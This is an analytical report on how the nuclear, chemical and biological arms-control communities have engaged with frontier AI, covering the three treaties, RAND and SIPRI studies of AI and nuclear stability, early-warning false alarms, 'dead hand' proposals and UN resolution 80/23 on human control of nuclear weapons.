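# How the nuclear, chemical and biological arms-control communities have engaged with frontier AI

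## The three weapons treaties, frontier AI and what counts as engagement

International control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons rests on three treaties: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Each treaty has a community of diplomats, officials, scientists and academic strategists who work on it. In the 2020s all three communities have had to form views on frontier AI. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Some specialists worry that AI will become part of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Others fear that a chatbot will help somebody make a nerve agent or a pathogen, and a few hope that AI will help detect governments that violate the treaties.

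The nuclear community may have engaged with AI earlier and more deeply than the chemical and biological communities, as is often said. But this depends a good deal on who counts as part of the nuclear community, which kind of AI they were discussing, and what counts as engagement.

### The treaties

Unlike the other two treaties, the NPT does not ban the weapon it covers. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them. Article VI commits all members to pursue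 negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Inspection also differs between the two groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body in Vienna, checks that the states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian reactors and plants into bombs. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these checks. None of its articles covers how the five run the command systems for their existing weapons, which is the subject of most of the nuclear debate about AI.

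NPT members meet roughly every five years at a review conference, where they seek consensus, meaning that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that the rules also permit a vote once the conference president has exhausted all efforts at agreement and waited 48 hours. A decision then needs the support of two thirds of the states voting, and those must also be a majority of the states taking part. Nobody has ever used this rule to adopt a decision, since the prevailing view is that an outcome without consensus would carry little political weight. This insistence on consensus has left recent conferences without an agreed outcome. Kimball (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the spring 2026 conference could not agree even on a "very modest" document, the third failure in a row.

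The CWC bans chemical weapons for every member state, with no privileged group like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, from India's national authority for the convention, reproduces the core promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. States that own such weapons must destroy them.

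It also has an organisation to enforce the ban, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its own inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for a "challenge inspection". The OPCW's overview *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. Under the treaty's *Article VIII The Organization*, all members sit in an annual conference and 41 of them sit in an Executive Council. The conference seeks consensus on matters of substance. If it fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority is enough, so on paper one government cannot stop the OPCW from acting.

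Three further provisions of Article VIII gave the OPCW a mandate to examine new technology long before anyone asked it about language models. The OPCW must consider how to use scientific advances in its verification work. Its review conferences must take scientific developments into account. Its head, the Director-General, must maintain a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts and may set up temporary working groups of scientists on particular questions.

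The BWC's ban is as absolute as the CWC's, but the treaty has almost none of the CWC's machinery for checking compliance. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* counts 189 member states and describes the treaty as the first multilateral one to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited their use. The BWC has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT each hold a veto there. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the result "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

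That is a little harsh. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the negotiating room, acknowledges that the convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The BWC does have a practice of working by consensus and an Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a UN office in Geneva with a handful of staff. The convention has no counterpart to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, although its members have been negotiating over one since 2022.

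All three treaties bind governments, and they apply to a software company or a lone terrorist only through national legislation. Article IV of the BWC, for instance, obliges each member to prevent the development of biological weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction. An AI developer's legal duties in this area therefore depend mostly on its home government, and the treaty meetings have no direct authority over the developer.

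### Frontier AI and the three places where it meets these weapons

A frontier model is one that is among the best at the time, so the term covers different systems in 2026 from those it covered in 2023. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a guide for diplomats that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded, uses the term more loosely. It applies "frontier" or "foundation" to the generative tools that reached the public in 2022, which developers had trained on vast amounts of internet data and which have general rather than specialised abilities. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) describes a foundation model as one that a supplier has pre-trained and that customers then finish training on their own data. Such a model can be quite modest, so the two words are better kept apart.

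Bajema and Zarka contrast generative tools with predictive or "narrow" AI, which does one well-defined task and learns from curated, often proprietary data. Armed forces and agencies have used narrow AI for more than a decade. A lot of what arms-control specialists have written about "AI" concerns these narrow systems or specialised scientific software. The best-known example from chemistry involved Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, which took a model it normally used to design drugs of low toxicity and had it look for highly toxic molecules instead. The model generated 40,000 candidates, some with a higher predicted toxicity than the nerve agent VX. It was generative AI, and it alarmed people for good reason, but it was not a frontier model, because it could design molecules but not explain to a novice how to make one.

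Three groups of people work on the safety of frontier models. Developers test their own models, and OpenAI has published work on whether a language model could help someone create a biological threat. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine the companies' models independently. Independent research groups do similar work. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run a study in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack with access to AI. Few of the people in these groups come from arms control, and until recently few arms controllers had reason to meet them.

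AI meets nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in three places, and discussions that run them together tend to go wrong.

AI can be a component of a weapon system. One example is software in a nuclear early-warning network that sifts sensor data for signs of a missile launch and passes its assessment to commanders. In such cases a state already has the weapon, and the fear is error, cyberattack or haste. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article for policymakers on benefits and drawbacks, takes this view of AI. It covers the whole nuclear enterprise around the warheads, deals mainly with machine learning in general, and treats humans as the most essential element of command and control.

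AI can also help someone acquire a weapon. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical chapter in Reinhold and colleagues, describes a German case from 2018. A supporter of Islamic State with no scientific training produced small amounts of the poison ricin by following instructions that contacts in Tunisia sent him through a messaging service. Blum observes that an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have given similar instructions. Specialists call the extra ability a person gains in this way "uplift". Such help can still fall far short of providing a weapon. The man was arrested before he could carry out his plan to pack ricin-coated ball bearings into an explosive vest, and Blum doubts that much of the poison would have survived the blast.

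Finally, AI can help verify a treaty. Fluegel mentions software that scans publications and other public information for hints of a secret bioweapons programme. But *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, argues that such tools also reveal how violations are usually detected, which a violator would want to know.

A state that develops a chemical weapon breaks the CWC whether or not AI helped, as Blum notes. The same is true of biological weapons under the BWC, and of nuclear weapons under the NPT for members without them. But a nuclear-armed state that puts machine learning into its early-warning network breaks none of the three treaties. So in chemistry and biology the question about AI is mostly how to keep an existing ban effective, while in the nuclear field it is largely whether to have new rules.

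Blum remarks that discussion of AI in the nuclear field has focused on command and control, and much less on making weapons. In chemistry and biology, the discussion has focused more on making weapons. Comparing the fields by number of publications would therefore be misleading, because the publications address different questions. A large nuclear literature on early warning, for example, is weak evidence that nuclear experts have thought hard about frontier models and proliferation.

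### Four yardsticks

"Engagement" is a vague word, and anybody can win the comparison by choosing the right meaning. Four yardsticks make it more definite.

*Expert study* is published work by people who know the weapons. Bajema and Zarka's guide is a typical example. Over a year, they surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons about each stage of weapons development, then held a workshop with experts from government, academia and industry. Expert study is the easiest kind of engagement to produce because it needs a grant and willing authors, but years of it can be published without any government taking notice.

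*A standing advisory process* is a body with a continuing mandate to tell treaty members what a new technology means for them, such as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. A one-off seminar does not count. In August 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the ISU held two dialogues on science and the BWC alongside an official session (UNIDIR, 2026). One of their subjects was how to design a lasting advisory mechanism, which the BWC does not yet have.

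*Agreed official text* is wording on AI that states have adopted together, and its weight varies. Diplomats treat consensus wording as "agreed language", which they can reuse in later negotiations without arguing it out again. Ebo and Prizeman note that wording passed by vote is less likely to be treated this way. Votes are routine in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its eightieth session. Even consensus text may not have every state's full support. In July 2025 the United States let a UN report on cyber security pass but dissociated itself from four of its paragraphs. Draft text carries the least weight because any state can still change its mind about it.

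*Working contact with developers or their models* means that weapons specialists test a model, advise on its safeguards or work with the company that built it. Attending the same meeting is a much weaker form of contact. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, held a roundtable on command and control for nuclear policy experts and AI specialists, which it wrote up in *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The roundtable counts as expert study unless the participants went on to work with models.

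The same four measures can give opposite results within one field, depending on whether they are applied to strategists or diplomats. Strategists, the scholars and former officials who write about deterrence and proliferation, can study AI without permission. Diplomats need permission because they speak for governments, and they can agree only on what other governments will accept. Bajema and Zarka also found that diplomats and policymakers did not know enough about how AI might open new routes to these weapons, which is why they wrote their guide.

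Diplomats' silence on AI is also hard to interpret. Kimball traces the failure of the 2026 NPT conference in large part to a dispute over Iran, in which the United States wanted the final document to include a sentence against an Iranian bomb and not to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. When a dispute like that blocks a final document, the paragraphs on every other subject are lost too, so the lack of an agreed NPT text on AI would not by itself prove that the delegates had ignored AI.

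Treaty secretariats are a separate group, and their freedom to act varies. OPCW staff may not take instructions from any government, and their Director-General can convene scientists without waiting for a treaty negotiation. The ISU has far less freedom to act, and the NPT has no secretariat of its own, relying on the IAEA for inspections and UNODA for meetings. Treating all these groups as one could obscure an inactive treaty forum if nuclear strategists were busy, or a small scholarly literature if the chemical secretariat was.

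The common claim that the nuclear field engaged with AI earlier and more deeply has some initial support. Nuclear strategists were already writing about AI by August 2018, when UN News reported on a BWC meeting that had spent two of its eight days on science and technology. The story mentioned worries about gene editing and "DIY biological laboratories", but not AI. One news story is weak evidence, though, and the biologists may simply have had their priorities right, since no language model in 2018 could have given a bioweapons maker much help. "Earlier" and "deeper" are also separate claims. For both to be true, the nuclear field would have to lead in advice, official text and contact with developers as well as in expert study, and lead on frontier models in particular. A head start among strategists on early-warning software would support only a much narrower claim.

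## Nuclear strategists and the stability debate before frontier models

The nuclear field has been interested in AI for almost as long as AI research has existed. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that work on chess programs would lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. A few years later the US Air Force supported the researchers who wrote the first working AI programs. Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn described a "doomsday machine", a computer that would recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate by itself. He meant it as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Geist and Lohn recount this history in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) and add that neither superpower's officials wanted to hand launch decisions to a computer.

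### Cold War alarms

Computers in warning systems were a more immediate problem. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and signalled an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the alarm as false. Geist and Lohn point out that a similar incident during a crisis might lead officials to order retaliation for an attack that never happened.

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. They reportedly considered a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would automatically launch the surviving intercontinental missiles if it could not reach the leadership after an attack. They seem to have rejected it for a version called Perimeter, which automatically passes launch authority down to field commanders but still needs a human to act. People often use the two names interchangeably, and so cite Perimeter as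 a precedent for full automation. Russian media report that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, but these reports are thin evidence for either claim.

The Americans were more interested in using AI to find targets. In the late 1980s, a project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. It used expert systems, an older kind of AI built on explicit rules.

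Arms-control researchers noticed these developments at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in its 1986 yearbook about "the possible substitution of computer decision for human decision". A year later it published a book on the subject with Oxford University Press, *Arms and artificial intelligence*, edited by Din (1987). The book had thirteen contributors, and SIPRI lists weapons and the verification of arms-control treaties among the book's subjects.

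The nuclear field started early, but this does not show thirty years of continuous study, and much of its detailed work on machine learning dates only from about 2017. In the preface to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, wrote that nobody had yet systematically documented how the new technologies might affect strategic stability. Boulanin, the volume's editor, added that much of the growing literature on military AI came out of UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under a convention that covers only conventional arms.

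### How RAND and SIPRI studied the problem

Geist and Lohn's study for RAND grew out of three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first. They worked through scenarios such as a collapse of the New START treaty that lets Russia pull ahead in strategic weapons, and looked for ways the states involved might be tempted to use AI.

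The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The group included prominent AI researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and weapons experts from the American nuclear laboratories. The third workshop, at an office near Washington, had 15 participants, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The workshops were only expert study, but they brought weapons specialists and AI researchers together five years before ChatGPT.

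The groups disagreed about whether AI could let a state find and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, thought the side hiding its missiles would be able to fool the machine looking for them. In these networks, one neural network learns to make fakes good enough to fool a second. The officials at the third workshop could not settle the question, possibly because most of them did not know the technique.

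Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might be able to do them, or might only seem able to, and wanted it kept out of nuclear war. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy could trick such systems, which could increase or reduce stability. The participants broadly agreed that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040. They expected the greatest risk just after AI became capable of a new task, before anyone understood how it could fail. They thought the same systems might later make fewer mistakes than people.

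The study records the informed opinions of a few dozen people, and Geist and Lohn acknowledge a likely bias in it. The AI engineers they consulted were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their profession, so the complacent view may have been underrepresented. Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside as having little relevance to nuclear strategy, because they reasoned that it would either save or destroy humanity anyway.

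SIPRI's project covered more regions. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the two-year project, which held regional workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo in 2018 and 2019. The first volume of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, on Europe and North America, has contributions from 14 experts. The second has contributions from 13 more, from East Asia, Russia and the United States, and the third covers South Asia. A further workshop in New York drew more than 25 people. The EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* lists participants from eleven countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

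The first volume presents armed forces that overlook the limits of machine learning as a greater worry than rebellious machines. Machine-learning systems can fail badly when conditions differ a little from their training, and an opponent can deceive them. Several contributors thought AI mostly made old nuclear risks worse, so old remedies such as lower alert levels and promises not to strike first would still help. Some also suggested a binding agreement on human control of launch decisions.

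In the 2020 final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues added data on the AI programmes of the nuclear-armed states and advised those states not to rush AI into their nuclear forces. But Saalman said in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* that AI was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, and that analysts also had to consider regional tensions and misread signals. In the same piece, Boulanin conceded that answers about who would adopt AI, and how, were still speculative because governments had disclosed so little.

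SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019) records that the institute announced the first volume just before a 2019 preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference. The strategists clearly wanted diplomats to read it, but the timing doesn't show whether they did.

### Finding the weapons that are supposed to survive

Both projects were about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its arsenal quickly. Stability depends heavily on the ability to retaliate. A surprise attack makes no sense if enough of the target's weapons would survive to strike back. Russia and China therefore put some of their missiles on mobile launchers, and the nuclear powers also hide missiles in submarines.

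AI could weaken this arrangement by searching satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for signs of the hidden weapons. The state that owns them then becomes less sure that they would survive an attack. In a crisis, it may feel pressure to use them before it loses them. In peacetime, it may build more, or adopt "launch on warning", which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) names a more varied nuclear force and launch on warning as two possible responses. Under launch on warning, a false alarm can start a war, as it could have in 1983.

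Even an attacker who knows exactly where a mobile launcher is must allow for its driving away while the missile is in flight. In the RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton ones. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby needed only one or two warheads, and conventional weapons might be enough from very close range. The threat therefore depends on moving weapons close to the targets as well as on better software. Geist and Lohn accordingly suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which is more practical than inspecting an algorithm.

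However, the fear that AI could find mobile missile launchers can change a state's behavior before AI is able to find them. Geist and Lohn interpret Russia's return to large silo-based missiles as a sign that its leaders had lost confidence in their mobile ones and were preparing to launch during an attack. If they are right about Russia's motives, this was already happening before anyone had shown that AI could find the launchers.

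Submarines are a more important target, and specialists still disagree about how much AI threatens them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation between two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi doubts that AI is close to making the oceans "transparent", though he thinks even a 10 per cent rise in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire is far more worried, and says planners cannot count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, has published an argument that AI could also help submarines hide, by controlling decoys such as underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. None of these sources offers a demonstration, so the vulnerability of submarines remains a forecast.

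### False alarms, decision time and trust in the machine

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that a leader who plans to launch on warning has traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check an alarm and choose a response, and argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten minutes.

Vaddi argues that automated warning might give a president extra minutes to think, because software can combine sensor data faster than people can. The danger is that a state uses the time saved to respond faster instead. Once software can assess an alarm in seconds, launch on warning looks more workable, and commanders can build procedures that assume a quick answer. Rivals who expect a faster response then have reason to speed up too, and leaders end up with less time to question the alarm than they had under the slower system. AI Frontiers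 notes that people under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans had time to discard several of their most dangerous early options.

A calculation with invented figures shows why time to doubt an alarm is so valuable. Suppose that on any given check of the sensors the probability of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000.

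Over a billion checks there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. The other 999,999,000 checks would produce about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

999 ÷ (999 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

If a machine launched on every alarm, about 99 in 100 of its launches would be responses to false alarms, even though it would detect 99.9 per cent of attacks.

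| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| A real attack has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| A second, fully independent system also raises an alarm | 99% |

AI could reduce the risk of accidental war if it made warning systems more reliable, as Geist and Lohn thought possible. Almost all of the benefit would come from fewer false alarms rather than better detection. But engineers would struggle to prove an error rate of one in a hundred million, because there are no data from a real nuclear exchange to test against. An enemy may also look for a pattern of launches that the system mistakes for harmless activity, and the 99.9 per cent detection rate would no longer hold if it found one.

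The prior probability of an attack matters just as much. An alarm that is almost certainly false on a quiet day is probably real if an attack was already fairly likely. Judging that likelihood depends on politics, and much of the relevant information doesn't come from radar.

A second system helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. They were not independent in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have declared a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake required information from outside the sensors.

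People are supposed to provide that check, but they tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias. Geist and Lohn expected this trust to grow as the machines succeeded. Once a program beats human experts at war games, commanders may rate its suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's, even though a game is much simpler than a nuclear crisis. Younger workshop participants seemed more comfortable with the idea than older ones, though this impression was anecdotal.

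*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a possible endpoint in which an automated chain processes all the warning data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader is still a human "in the loop", but has no other information on which to base a decision. In the worked example, a leader who heard only that the system caught 99.9 per cent of attacks could not know that the alarm was probably false.

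### The American "dead hand" proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin drew a different lesson from shrinking decision time, proposing in 2019 that the United States build an automated response system. AI would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions that leaders had made in advance. An enemy may be tempted to strike if it believes it can do so fast enough to prevent any American order to retaliate, and an automatic response would remove that temptation. The Modern War Institute article mentions American analysts who make a similar case for an AI-enabled dead hand and also claim it would make American threats more credible.

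Geist and Lohn accept that automatic, overwhelming retaliation is well suited to deterring an attack out of the blue, but they object that wars may well begin in other ways. In a crisis, governments move their forces to send signals and misunderstandings multiply, so an automatic response is a "recipe for disaster".

McGuire does not mention Lowther and McGiffin, but his argument against automation is more specific to the United States. He says the country has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders and can expect its officers to carry out a president's order, so removing human decision-making would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. He thinks Russia has better reason to automate because its leaders trust their own chain of command less. He treats the Russian system as automated, but Geist and Lohn describe Perimeter as keeping a human in the chain.

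The false-alarm calculation also counts against the proposal, but only against versions in which the machine fires on warning, because a false alarm could set it off. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership would be much harder to set off by mistake, but it would not save missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Solving the problem of short warning requires a fast launch, which is also what makes the proposal dangerous.

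By 2025 some specialists no longer saw entrusting the launch decision to a computer as a realistic option. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* states that nobody has made a serious proposal to do so. That claim is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, unless theirs doesn't count as serious or a decision that leaders made in advance still counts as human.

AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that no government is likely to delegate a launch at all. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share their most important power. AI would also have to resist enemy manipulation, which has proved very difficult, and would have no real nuclear wars to learn from. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is suggestive, but a government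 that wanted such a system might not request proposals openly.

The prediction is most convincing for the United States and China, whose leaders have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute article describes Russia's position as more ambiguous. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", but that wording doesn't specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch it.

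### From the launch button to everything around it

If delegated launch is unlikely, the main risk is that the people deciding whether to launch will be misinformed. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He regards automated launch as well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI in the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapon systems around nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that warns leaders of attack and carries their orders. A small error in one system could pass into another and reach a president as part of a confident assessment, perhaps without anyone in the room knowing that AI had helped produce it.

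AI in conventional operations could also lead to nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, their loss may look like the start of a nuclear attack, even if no nuclear system uses AI. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer add that opaque advice from a machine can push a decision-maker towards acting. An AI Frontiers article, written partly in response to publicity about language models playing war games, calls for limits on hypersonic weapons before further rules on AI and launch, because those weapons are physical objects that already reduce the time for decisions.

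Amadae and Avin (2019) raised similar ideas in *Autonomy and machine learning as risk factors*, a chapter in SIPRI's first volume. They complained that most attention had gone to command systems and delivery vehicles, and instead examined indirect effects from more peripheral systems. The later writers have made that minority concern central and treat it as much more immediate. Geist and Lohn thought AI could plausibly advise on escalation by 2040, at least for some parts of the decision. In September 2025, Shanahan reported that American federal agencies were already trying out generative AI tools, and he feared that the tools' output would enter assessments used for nuclear planning.

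Shanahan gives no example of this having happened, and he admits that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis. Experts also describe the present situation differently. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, while McGuire says AI has to be throughout the American network, except in the decision to use the weapons.

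Shanahan identifies language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) as the new technical element. He considered even the frontier models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Judging whether that is still true requires knowledge of both the models and the weapons. Vaddi says he knows less than McGuire about what AI can and cannot do for nuclear policy, and he says the same of many of the nuclear and non-proliferation specialists who now work on AI.

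## Diplomacy on human control of nuclear weapons

Since 2022, several governments have made political promises on human control. These promises cover different parts of the nuclear system, despite their similar wording. Governments have never negotiated the binding agreement on launch decisions that some of SIPRI's contributors wanted. In 2025, Mexico brought the subject of human control to the UN General Assembly.

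### The pledges of 2022 to 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint pledge in a paper for the August 2022 NPT review conference, promising to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico sponsored, quotes these words as long-standing French and British policy. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used almost the same wording and applied it to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

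"Informing" is the most ambitious word in the pledge because it extends the three governments' commitment to the steps before a launch order, such as using early-warning sensors and intelligence reports to inform a president's decision. Shanahan thinks the greater danger lies in those steps. However, the pledge covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

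In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a non-binding list of good practices that asked all states to keep human control over the same nuclear actions. That November it opened a revised version for other governments to endorse, without the nuclear clause. Most of the governments that have endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the United States may have cut the clause because it would have committed them to little. Still, it gave up an early chance to turn a promise by three allies into a wider rule.

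On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", wording that the General Assembly later quoted. The statement brought in China, which had not joined the 2022 pledge, but it is much narrower than the pledge because it leaves out everything that informs the decision. Such a statement also does not bind a president's successors, and Biden left office two months later.

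### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consulting other governments about a General Assembly resolution in July 2025. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October and stressed that it had no budget implications and set up no new process, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

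In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It then urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that any such systems that use AI will stay under human control and will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It asks these states to voluntarily tell other governments how they put these policies into practice. In the last two paragraphs, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which treaty meetings could help develop, and puts the subject on its 2026 agenda.

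Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding. It also has a small loophole, since a strict reader could apply the NPT's definition of "nuclear-weapon State" and conclude that the Assembly did not ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish anything. India, however, calls itself a nuclear-weapon state.

Little in the resolution is specific to frontier AI. The preamble lists "hallucinations", a term people mostly use for generative models, among the possible failures. Otherwise the text treats AI as a single technology, and most of the risks it raises, such as shorter decision times and loss of human oversight, would apply equally to the machine learning that SIPRI and RAND studied before 2020.

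None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The preamble takes note of the promises by China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Australian delegate presented the resolution as support for those promises, but all four governments declined to vote for it.

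Russia argued to the committee that it made no sense to separate AI in nuclear systems from strategic stability as a whole, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss such a sensitive matter mainly among themselves. It also called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Without those definitions, it said, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

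France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected instead that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, according to a January 2026 paper by Mennesson and Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China's reasons for abstaining were similar. Pakistan thought the draft ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them. India said, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

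The complaint that the resolution says too little about AI's benefits is fair. The preamble welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament or reduce risk, but it does not mention better early warning, which Geist and Lohn thought could lower the chance of an accidental war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. But Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the opportunities and still voted in favour, so this objection is probably not the whole reason for the three votes against. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they should behave.

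The American vote may also reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI. Klare notes that the United States supported a resolution on military AI in general in 2024, then opposed its successor in 2025 as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Such a dislike cannot explain the positions of Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, none of which voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI or abstained. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and a resolution on autonomous weapons got 164 votes the same day. These five nuclear-armed states were therefore willing to let the UN discuss AI in warfare, but not to support a resolution on AI in their own nuclear command systems.

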